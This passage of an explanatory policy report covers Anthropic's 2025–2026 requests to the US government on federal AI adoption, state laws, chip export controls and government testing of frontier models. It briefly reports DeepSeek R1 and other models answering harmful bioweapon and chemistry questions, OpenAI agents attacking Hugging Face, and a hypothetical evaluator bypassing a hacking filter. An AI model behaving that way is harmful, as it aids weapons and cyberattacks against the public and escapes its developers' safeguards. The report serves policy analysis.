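The other three concerned prosperity. Anthropic wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, AI tools throughout the federal government, and better economic statistics. It suggested that the Census Bureau ask people and businesses which tasks they use AI for, and that the White House study how AI might change the tax base.

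Anthropic made one request only in the conclusion, asking the administration to "encourage" AI companies to disclose more about how they develop, test and protect their models. This request became much more important to the company over the next few months.

### AI in every federal office

Anthropic proposed that the government find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add suitable AI systems to that work. Almost all office work involves text, so the proposal covered nearly every federal office job. Anthropic said it would in effect give every government worker an AI assistant.

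The first steps would be an inventory of this work and then some early uses of AI, which Anthropic expected to reveal what was keeping agencies from using AI more widely. The White House would then have the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, work with Congress on these obstacles and include large AI purchases in the budget. A separate effort across agencies would remove rules that slowed the introduction of AI.

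Civilian agencies would start with their largest programmes, where the public would notice the benefit. Anthropic suggested tax processing, health care for veterans, paperwork at the health department and the backlog at the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. It did not describe how any of these would work, but an AI system could, for example, summarise the medical records in a disability claim, identify missing documents and draft a letter requesting them. A clerk would then check its work and decide the claim.

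Anthropic wanted the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to form a working group that would recommend faster ways to buy AI without lowering security and reliability standards. The council responsible for the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook most federal agencies follow when buying goods and services, would then consider amending it. Defence and intelligence officials would therefore have helped shape rules that also apply to civilian agencies.

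Anthropic also recommended building on President Joe Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its accompanying framework, which encouraged agencies to try out leading models and required them to manage the risks. The suggestion was bold because the new administration had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on its first day.

The case for the proposal is strong where staff spend their days copying information between forms. But Anthropic gave no estimate of the costs or savings and did not explain how a citizen could challenge a mistake. If a system misread one record in 100 and clerks caught half the mistakes, an office handling a million records a year would still act on 5,000 misread records.

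Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the proposal. It already had federal agencies as customers, and an AI assistant for every federal worker would be a very large order. Under its lab security heading, it suggested that the government require better security from its AI suppliers. That is a sensible condition for sensitive work, but it would probably also favour companies that, like Anthropic, had already invested heavily in security.

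### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI sent its own proposals a week later, on 13 March. In them, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, also warned that China was determined to lead in AI and promised that "democratic AI" would prevail. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wanted more energy infrastructure, wider government use of AI and a federal office to test models for security risks.

The two companies differed most on regulation. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced by early March 2025. It proposed protecting companies that voluntarily cooperated with federal testers from state rules on the security of frontier models. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said companies that worked with the federal government should not "have to go through the state stuff". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could grant that protection. Its argument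 relied on competition with China, because states can enforce their laws much more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones.

OpenAI's other main request was that the government protect the ability of American models to learn from copyrighted material. In its summary, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the United States could do this and "avoid forfeiting our AI lead" to China. The companies also disagreed on chips. OpenAI wanted to remove limits on how many AI chips many countries could buy, while Anthropic wanted to lower the number that some countries could buy without a review.

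Anthropic did not mention copyright in its submission, but AI Progress (2025), a lobbying coalition whose members included Anthropic and OpenAI, did so in comments sent on 14 March. The coalition asked policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use, meaning that US copyright law permits it without the owner's consent. It also opposed "undue regulatory burdens" at federal and state level. Anthropic's submission therefore makes its position look further from OpenAI's than it was.

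### The scorecard

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. They wrote in the introduction that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. Amodei makes a similar argument about power and rules.

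The Plan lists recommendations for federal agencies under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It has no legal force of its own, but Trump signed three executive orders with it that bind agencies. They cover political bias in AI, permits for data centres and exports of American AI. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the Plan's recommendations, as archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

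| Heading | What Anthropic asked for | What the Action Plan contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Keep the AI Safety Institute; develop national security tests with AI companies; hire experts; provide classified computing | CAISI leads tests of frontier models with their developers and assesses foreign models; agencies recruit AI researchers and use more classified computing | Adopted |
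| Export controls | Control the H20; require anti-smuggling agreements; lower the threshold for review; fund enforcement; control some model weights | Better tracking of chips; new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment; pressure on allies to match US rules | Partly adopted |
| Lab security | Secure channels with intelligence agencies; faster clearances; standards for AI data centres | Cooperation with AI companies against hackers and insiders; standards for high-security data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use | Partly adopted |
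| Energy | 50 gigawatts by 2027; faster permits; use of federal land | Faster permits; use of federal land; a stronger grid; no target in gigawatts | Partly adopted |
| Government adoption | An inventory of work that AI could assist; money in the budget; new purchasing rules | Access to AI and training for all employees who could benefit; a shared purchasing system; a list of military work to automate | Partly adopted |
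| Economic monitoring | New survey questions on AI use; studies of computing power, growth and the tax base | Studies of AI and jobs from existing data; a research hub at the Labor Department | Partly adopted |

Anthropic could reasonably be judged to have got more of what it asked for on government adoption. The White House told agencies to give AI tools to every employee whose work could benefit, "to the maximum extent practicable", which is very close to Anthropic's request for an AI assistant for every worker. The plan left out the government-wide inventory, the budget request and the working group on purchasing rules that Anthropic had asked for. The closest it came to an inventory was an instruction to the Defense Department to identify work suitable for automation and switch over permanently wherever automation succeeded.

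The White House also added a condition that Anthropic had not sought, that agencies buy large language models only from developers who ensured that their systems were objective and "free from top-down ideological bias". Companies selling AI to the government now had to satisfy officials that their models were politically neutral as well as secure.

### Did Anthropic influence the Plan?

Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its submission. The submission may have influenced some of them, but the overlap isn't good evidence of that, because many others asked for the same things. IAPP found that organisations' comments frequently called for data centres, energy, worker training and cooperation between government and industry. The administration also had its own reasons for wanting several of these things. Trump had made energy a priority from his first day in office,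 before Anthropic sent its submission.

Unusual requests are a better test of Anthropic's influence, since few others would have made them. The White House adopted neither the 50-gigawatt target nor the study of the tax base, and the Plan contains nothing about the H20. Two of Anthropic's chip requests were already outdated, because the Commerce Department had announced in May that it would scrap the Biden-era rule they were meant to change.

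The documents contain no evidence that the submission changed a particular decision, but they can't rule out that Anthropic had influence. Influence can also work through meetings and phone calls that leave no trace in public documents, and because the rules allowed reuse without attribution, officials could have used Anthropic's ideas without crediting the company.

OpenAI does no better by this test. The White House recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and limit funding where those rules might make the funding less effective. IAPP thought this went as far towards blocking state laws as the administration could go without Congress, but it fell well short of the protection OpenAI wanted. The Plan does not mention copyright, although Trump said in his speech announcing it that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it hinders innovation.

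### What Anthropic thought of the result

Anthropic responded on the day the Plan came out, welcoming the faster permits, the wider use of AI in government and the support for CAISI. It also praised something it had not requested in March, new funding priorities for research into how models work and how to control them.

Anthropic's response slightly overstated what the Plan did for government adoption. It credited the Plan with giving OMB the task of removing "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles", but those words come from Anthropic's own submission. The Plan gives OMB narrower jobs, such as finding regulations that hinder AI and helping to set up the shared purchasing system.

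Anthropic had two main complaints. The administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, which Anthropic thought contradicted the Plan's own statement about denying adversaries advanced computing power. Anthropic also "would have liked to see" more in the Plan on a national transparency standard, which would require leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and on how they manage catastrophic risks. It had not formally requested such a standard in March, when it asked the government only to encourage disclosure, but by July it had published a detailed proposal.

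### The fight over state laws

Anthropic had already clashed with the administration's allies in Congress over its demand for a national standard. In the spring of 2025, Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times* in June. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he called it "far too blunt an instrument" but accepted that a patchwork of state laws could be burdensome and make it harder to compete with China.

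Amodei objected that Congress had nothing to put in place of the state laws. In a passage quoted by Quartz, he wrote that without a federal plan the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy as a backstop. He expected that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, so he thought ten years without state rules would be reckless. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The vote had many causes, and Amodei's article was at most a small one.

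In its response to the Plan, Anthropic said it would keep opposing attempts to stop states from acting if the federal government did not. In September it endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that month.

In October, Sacks accused Anthropic on the social network X of regulatory capture, meaning shaping regulation to benefit oneself at the expense of competitors or the public. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of AI. Sacks wrote that the company was spreading fear as a strategy and was mainly responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

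The general worry is reasonable, because a rule doesn't cost less to follow when the company is smaller. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 10 percent of revenue for a start-up earning $50 million, but less than 0.1 percent for Anthropic, whose sales were then running at about $7 billion a year. Anthropic had pointed out in July that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks. A law requiring such frameworks would therefore cost these three companies little.

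Amodei replied a week later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He listed areas where the company agreed with the administration, including Anthropic's praise for the Plan, and its work for the government, including a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

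The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, at least for this law. It is a weaker answer for larger rivals, since a company such as Meta or xAI might have to change its practices more than Anthropic would. Sacks's claim about the rush of state laws is the least convincing part of his attack, because OpenAI had counted 781 bills six months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and one company is unlikely to have been behind most of them.

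Requests that don't call for regulation can be self-interested too. OpenAI's proposal to escape state rules would have saved it money, as would the copyright protection that both companies sought through AI Progress. The White House had invited all of these requests.

The administration continued to oppose state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. By the end of the year, Congress had passed neither a ban on state laws nor the transparency standard that Amodei wanted in their place.

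## What has Anthropic asked for on chip exports, and who opposes it?

In March 2025, Anthropic made four requests on chip exports. Two would have changed a regulation that the Trump administration scrapped two months later. The administration granted a third request for about three months, then reversed itself. But by December 2026, partly because of a scandal at Nvidia, Congress was close to passing controls that go well beyond Anthropic's requests.

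### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, days before leaving office. Earlier controls had mainly concerned China and a few other countries. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the new rule also set how many advanced chips the rest of the world could import, where buyers could install them and how they had to secure them. Close allies could buy almost freely, China could buy none, and most other countries were in a middle group, Tier 2, with limited access.

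Anthropic wanted stricter terms for Tier 2 countries. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* proposed that countries with a high risk of chip smuggling sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Under the agreement, they would have to align their export controls with American ones, take measures against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

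Anthropic also wanted to lower the number of chips that Tier 2 buyers could order without a licence. The limit was 1,700 Nvidia H100s, which *Anthropic's recommendations to OSTP* values at about $40 million. Smugglers could stay below the limit by splitting their purchases, and 30 orders of 1,699 chips would give them more than 50,000.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, urged the new administration to keep the rule. It also proposed one relaxation, letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centres get more chips by signing agreements. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage*, a post on its website, mentions smugglers who hid processors in a false pregnancy belly or packed them with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson answered that China had half of the world's AI researchers and that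 America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", Times of Ahmedabad (2025) reported.

The Commerce Department announced two weeks later that it would withdraw the rule. It promised "much simpler" guidance, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) advised keeping a revised system of tiers, and described the alternative, in which Washington makes separate deals and uses chips as leverage in wider negotiations. The administration then negotiated chip sales with individual governments, notably the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Such deals could include the conditions that Anthropic proposed, but a negotiator who also wants investment or a trade concession has a reason to relax them.

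### From the H20 to the H200

Anthropic argued for controlling Nvidia's H20 chip because of its usefulness for reinforcement learning. Most of the computing in this kind of training goes into generating answers, and how fast a chip does that depends heavily on how fast it can read its memory. Nvidia had cut the H20's processing speed to comply with the export rules but had given it very fast memory. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported that Anthropic therefore considered the H20 weaker than the H100 for initial training but excellent for generating text.

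The Commerce Department stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, and allowed them again in July. The following month, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, in return for a 25 percent share. The H200 scores almost seven times as high as the H20 on total processing performance, the measure the export list uses.

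In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared allowing AI chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison conveys how dangerous he expects powerful AI to be, but it exaggerates the effect of a single shipment. North Korea could use a warhead immediately, while a chip adds a small amount to a country's computing power and may only be used to recommend videos. The risk depends on the total computing power, so quantity matters far more for chips than for warheads.

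*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had not delivered any of these chips by that date, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending the H200 to China.

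### Why more enforcement money might not be enough

Fourth, Anthropic asked for more money for the officials who enforce the controls. The AI Action Plan promised better tracking of chips but no new funding. The biggest recent enforcement case suggests a lack of money was only part of the problem.

A larger budget pays for more investigators, but it doesn't ensure that their superiors act on what they find. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to *New York Times* reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies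 to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, until 23 November 2026.

### What Anthropic asked the Senate for

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, presented a longer list to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. As Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, put it, the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough either. He made four recommendations:

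- **Chips.** The administration had kept Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, out of China. It should also refuse to sell chips of the H200's class, whoever made them.
- **Chipmaking equipment.** Allies should match American controls, and Chinese factories should lose access to foreign tools, components and servicing. American factories should not use Chinese tools.
- **Remote access.** The government should stop Chinese companies from renting controlled chips abroad, and consider barring them from all leading American models, not only Anthropic's.
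- **Trusted AI.** The United States and its allies should agree on voluntary standards, starting with tests before release and published results.

Chhabra lost on chips within a week, when the administration announced the H200 decision. He has done better on remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, but according to the commentator alimcforever (2026), in *Nvidia, China and the Weaponisation of “National Security”*, the bill then sat in the Senate Banking Committee for 294 days without a hearing. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese AI developers renting chips remotely.

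By July 2026 Anthropic was also arguing that unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese companies close the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The company wants Congress to make the practice clearly illegal. An American court would struggle to punish a developer in Beijing, but a clear law could help prosecutors pursue resellers and account brokers in countries that cooperate with Washington. Legislators would have to define the offence narrowly enough to exclude legitimate distillation.

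### Three bills in one defence bill

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress to pass the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He argued that the United States could get "the best of both worlds" by combining careful regulation at home with strong export controls. Zvi supports the same three bills in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he had not read them in full.

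Supporters want to add all three to the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy law that Congress has passed every year for decades. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that party leaders agreed to include them and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text.

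| Bill | What it would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict remote access to advanced chips | It limits the president's freedom to negotiate |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported AI chips | Chipmakers called the technology untested |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and impose them if they refuse | It overrides allied governments and hurts their companies |

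The AI OVERWATCH Act restricts chip exports less than Chhabra wanted. The ban that Eastland describes covers Blackwell-class chips and above, so China could apparently still buy the H200 under licence. A draft that circulated in November would have made the ban permanent, according to Lau and colleagues. But a ban lasting 18 months from the end of 2026 would still run to mid-2028, covering most of the period in which Anthropic expects powerful AI to arrive.

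Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require chips sent abroad to have location tracking or some other means of monitoring inventory. One method uses the speed of light to work out the farthest away a chip could be. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times how long a signed reply takes to come back. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Guangzhou could not reply to a server in Singapore that quickly, because the two cities are some 2,600 kilometres apart.

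An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia itself announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips' location, which considerably weakens the technical objection. The remaining difficulty is that if a chip stops responding, officials would know that it had disappeared but not where it went.

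The MATCH Act concerns the Dutch company ASML and toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron in Japan. The Netherlands has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019 and restricted its best DUV machines in 2023. The bill would cover most of the remaining DUV models, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Allies would have eight months to adopt the restrictions, after which Washington would apply its own rules to their companies.

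Chhabra considers equipment America's most durable leverage, because China can stockpile or smuggle finished chips more easily than a full set of tools. But China has stockpiled machines too. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. A ban on new sales would not affect those machines, but they would gradually wear out if toolmakers were barred from servicing them. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so toolmakers will need American permission to service restricted machines in China but will not face an outright ban.

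### How the Nvidia affair changed the politics

A year earlier, Nvidia had won a similar fight. Republican Senator Jim Banks had proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the 2025 defence bill. The objection to the bill was serious, because foreign customers would never know whether an American buyer might take their place in the queue, and some would look for a supplier with fewer conditions.

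On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He admitted an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value over the following days. Trump and Vice-President JD Vance then pressed the board to reinstate him, which it did on 23 November. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of inventing spy stories.

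Huang testified to House members behind closed doors on 1 December. He said that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that he had never believed Alice Huang was a spy. According to Gregory Meeks, a Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang also accepted that some chips had reached China. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Republican leaders who had mostly kept quiet about the H200 now predicted new limits. They had another reason to hurry, since Democrats take over both chambers in January and could then write the rules.

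House and Senate members were already moving to put the three measures into the defence bill in July, before the scandal, when Beijing condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The scandal weakened the bills' most effective opponent just as negotiators had to settle the final text.

Trump may object, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that the president needs the defence bill for military spending and would have to sign almost anything in it. In the same report, an advocate of AI safety measures put the chance of at least a couple of the bills passing at up to 65 percent. The estimate came before Scott's approval became known.

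### The case against the controls

Nvidia's best argument, that a ban gives the Chinese market to Huawei, still holds after the scandal. Huawei could use the revenue to improve its chips and then sell them abroad. Nvidia can also point to its own lost sales. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

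The argument is strongest for chips that Huawei could soon match. It is weaker for Blackwell-class chips, because Huawei cannot yet make anything comparable in large numbers and Chinese developers who got Blackwells would train better models straight away. The Trump administration seems to accept this distinction, since Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwells from China while allowing the H200.

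The argument for presidential flexibility is that China has leverage through the rare earths and magnets American factories need, and a president who can relax chip controls has something to offer in return. Technology also changes faster than legislation, so a list of banned chips that suits 2026 may be pointless or harmful two years later. The bills' supporters answer that presidents have used this freedom badly. The administration sold access to the H200 for a share of the revenue, and its licences covered firms with ties to suppliers of China's military, according to the *New York Times*. An 18-month ban is a reasonable compromise because Congress would have to revisit the question.

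Allied governments have the strongest complaint. The Netherlands and the European Commission oppose the MATCH Act, which would let the US government regulate a Dutch company's sales if the Dutch government refused to. China accounted for 19 percent of revenue at the Dutch toolmaker ASML in the first nine months of 2026, and a larger share at Tokyo Electron and the American company Applied Materials. These sales help pay for the research that keeps the toolmakers ahead of Chinese competitors.

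The bill would also affect more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's market for chipmaking tools has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter, and a ban would probably speed up that growth. But SMIC uses the same machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer work, against a usual 80 percent, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same output, and more machines would help it make them. A ban limited to factories that make advanced chips would spare the car industry, but only if inspectors could be sure that the machines stayed where ASML had installed them.

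### Does Anthropic ask for controls to protect its sales?

Critics say Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting chip exports. Chinese companies offer capable models at a fraction of Claude's price, and a shortage of chips makes it harder for them to train new models or serve more customers. Anthropic also needs enormous numbers of chips, and wafers TSMC uses for Chinese orders are unavailable for American ones.

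After the scandal, the podcaster Aaron Day made a cruder version of the argument in *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*. He argues that Anthropic will have to raise its prices to pay for about $900 billion in promised spending, and that free open-weight models, which Huang supported, are an obstacle to that. Day identifies a motive but offers no evidence that Anthropic had any part in Huang's resignation.

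Amodei answers that Anthropic follows the same policy itself. Its September 2025 ban on majority-Chinese-owned companies also applies to their subsidiaries in other countries. Amodei said the ban affected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). He said the company was asking for the same thing for chips, and that this was "not some attempt to manipulate" the chip market.

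Anthropic has not published the accounts behind that figure. If the loss was $300 million a year, it was about 6 percent of the company's sales, which were then running at a little over $5 billion a year. That is a real loss, but a company growing so quickly could afford it. The ban also helped Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese developers to study and distil Claude and by strengthening the company's reputation with American defence and intelligence customers. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic did not want American AI to help Chinese platforms win global market share, an aim that serves national policy and Anthropic's sales equally well.

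Amodei's criticism of Nvidia is harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic depends on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Amodei publicly made the North Korea comparison two months later.

The evidence suggests that Amodei believes in the controls and that Anthropic benefits from them. Neither determines whether the policy is right. But because Anthropic benefits, legislators should rely on independent estimates of what each control achieves, especially for the MATCH Act, where Dutch and Japanese companies would bear much of the cost.

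## What should governments test, and how should they help secure AI labs?

Export controls limit what Chinese companies can build, but they don't stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model or a spy from copying one. So Anthropic also asks governments to test the most capable models and help AI companies guard them. In March 2025 it wanted the American government to be able to test models, and by June 2026 it wanted the government to be able to stop their release.

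### Who does the testing?

In 2025 Anthropic told the White House that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, according to the company's own tests and voluntary exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes. It also cited DeepSeek's R1, which it did not yet consider dangerous but which answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when testers made their malicious intent obvious. A more capable open-weight successor that behaved the same way would be a lasting problem. Anthropic therefore wanted officials to examine foreign models as well as American ones.

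It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and its agreements with companies. The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would write national security tests with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Homeland Security departments. Testers would need classified computers because a good test of whether a model can help design a nerve agent includes details the government keeps secret.

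The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and kept its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, though MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing before release. CAISI would examine their models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

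CAISI's most visible publications were its assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. These stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes an organisation in poor shape, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please AI companies, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money.

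After Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CAISI also became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still produces some public work. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, and tested about 30 models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Such a benchmark helps testers but doesn't replace the government's own published verdict on a new model.

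### Why Anthropic stopped settling for disclosure

Amodei had at first preferred disclosure laws because he thought detailed rules written too early would miss the real dangers. His evidence was the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, a company could easily spend 95 percent of its effort on items that mattered little while the list left out some of the biggest risks. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a law than in a company's own rules, because Congress may need years to amend one.

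Claude Mythos Preview changed Amodei's assessment because its hacking skills made one danger concrete. In 2025 Anthropic had made compulsory testing conditional on evidence of danger, and its own model now provided that evidence. The British government's tests showed American models improving unusually sharply at hacking that April, which makes it harder to dismiss the alarm as marketing. Amodei expected biological risks to follow soon.

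He compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposed modelling its regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration. The White House was considering a similar approach. In May Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

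### The June 2026 framework

Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Ten thousand chips that can each do 1,000 trillion operations per second would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days at 40 percent of capacity.

A fixed compute threshold will cover fewer developers as training becomes more efficient. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations now will need about a ninth of that in two years, and its developer will fall below the threshold. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on abilities may have to replace the fixed one, and wants the responsible agency to review the criteria every year.

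The tests cover four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot reliably stop it. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, a report on each significantly more capable model, and a general risk report at least every six months. They would also have to report critical incidents to the government within 15 days.

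Suppose these rules have been law for a year and a company with $2 billion in AI revenue trains a model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

1. The company tests the model for all four risks. It finds that the model can break into the control systems of a water utility, so it adds a filter that blocks such requests.
2. It releases the model and publishes the test results. In its next risk report, it concludes that the remaining danger is low.
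3. An independent evaluator receives the model and the uncensored report, and can question the company. After two days it finds a way round the filter and publishes a review that rejects the company's conclusion.
4. The agency now has grounds to act, because the evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. It asks a court to stop the company from releasing any further covered model until it fixes the problem. In an extreme case it could also seek limits on the model already on sale.
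5. The company repairs the filter, the evaluator confirms that it works, and the restriction ends.

If the same model gave biased answers or bad medical advice, the agency could not use these powers. Anthropic proposes further protections against political misuse, which might require the agency to go to court for every remedy, hold all developers to the same standard, and act only on a fixed list of violations.

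The example also shows how the framework differs from Amodei's comparison with aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airliner before it carries passengers, but the company in the example sold its model before the evaluator had finished. Anthropic would require developers to engage an evaluator "regularly", but it doesn't make a favourable review a condition of release. Congress could add that condition, and Anthropic presents its enforcement measures as a range of options. Without it, a model with Mythos-like skills could be on sale for months before anyone outside the company objected.

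On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published the framework, the government used other means to restrict two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to them on national security grounds. Anthropic disabled both for all customers the next day, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald (2026), perhaps because it could not check everyone's nationality overnight. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the move unprecedented. Fable 5 later went back on sale.

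The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders had good reason to wonder whether security was its only motive. The episode strengthens the case for the procedural protections Anthropic proposes, because American officials can already block a model without an independent evaluation or a published finding.

### What governments adopted instead

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to selected "trusted partners", which can use their access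 to strengthen critical infrastructure. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The scheme is voluntary, and the order says it creates no licensing requirement. The White House finished the details on 3 August but did not publish them. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the companies involved were essentially relying on memory. It also reported that the scheme had no process for public reports of incidents that models cause before release. That omission is notable because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

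The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no expert outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already work for the agencies concerned and do not depend on AI companies for money.

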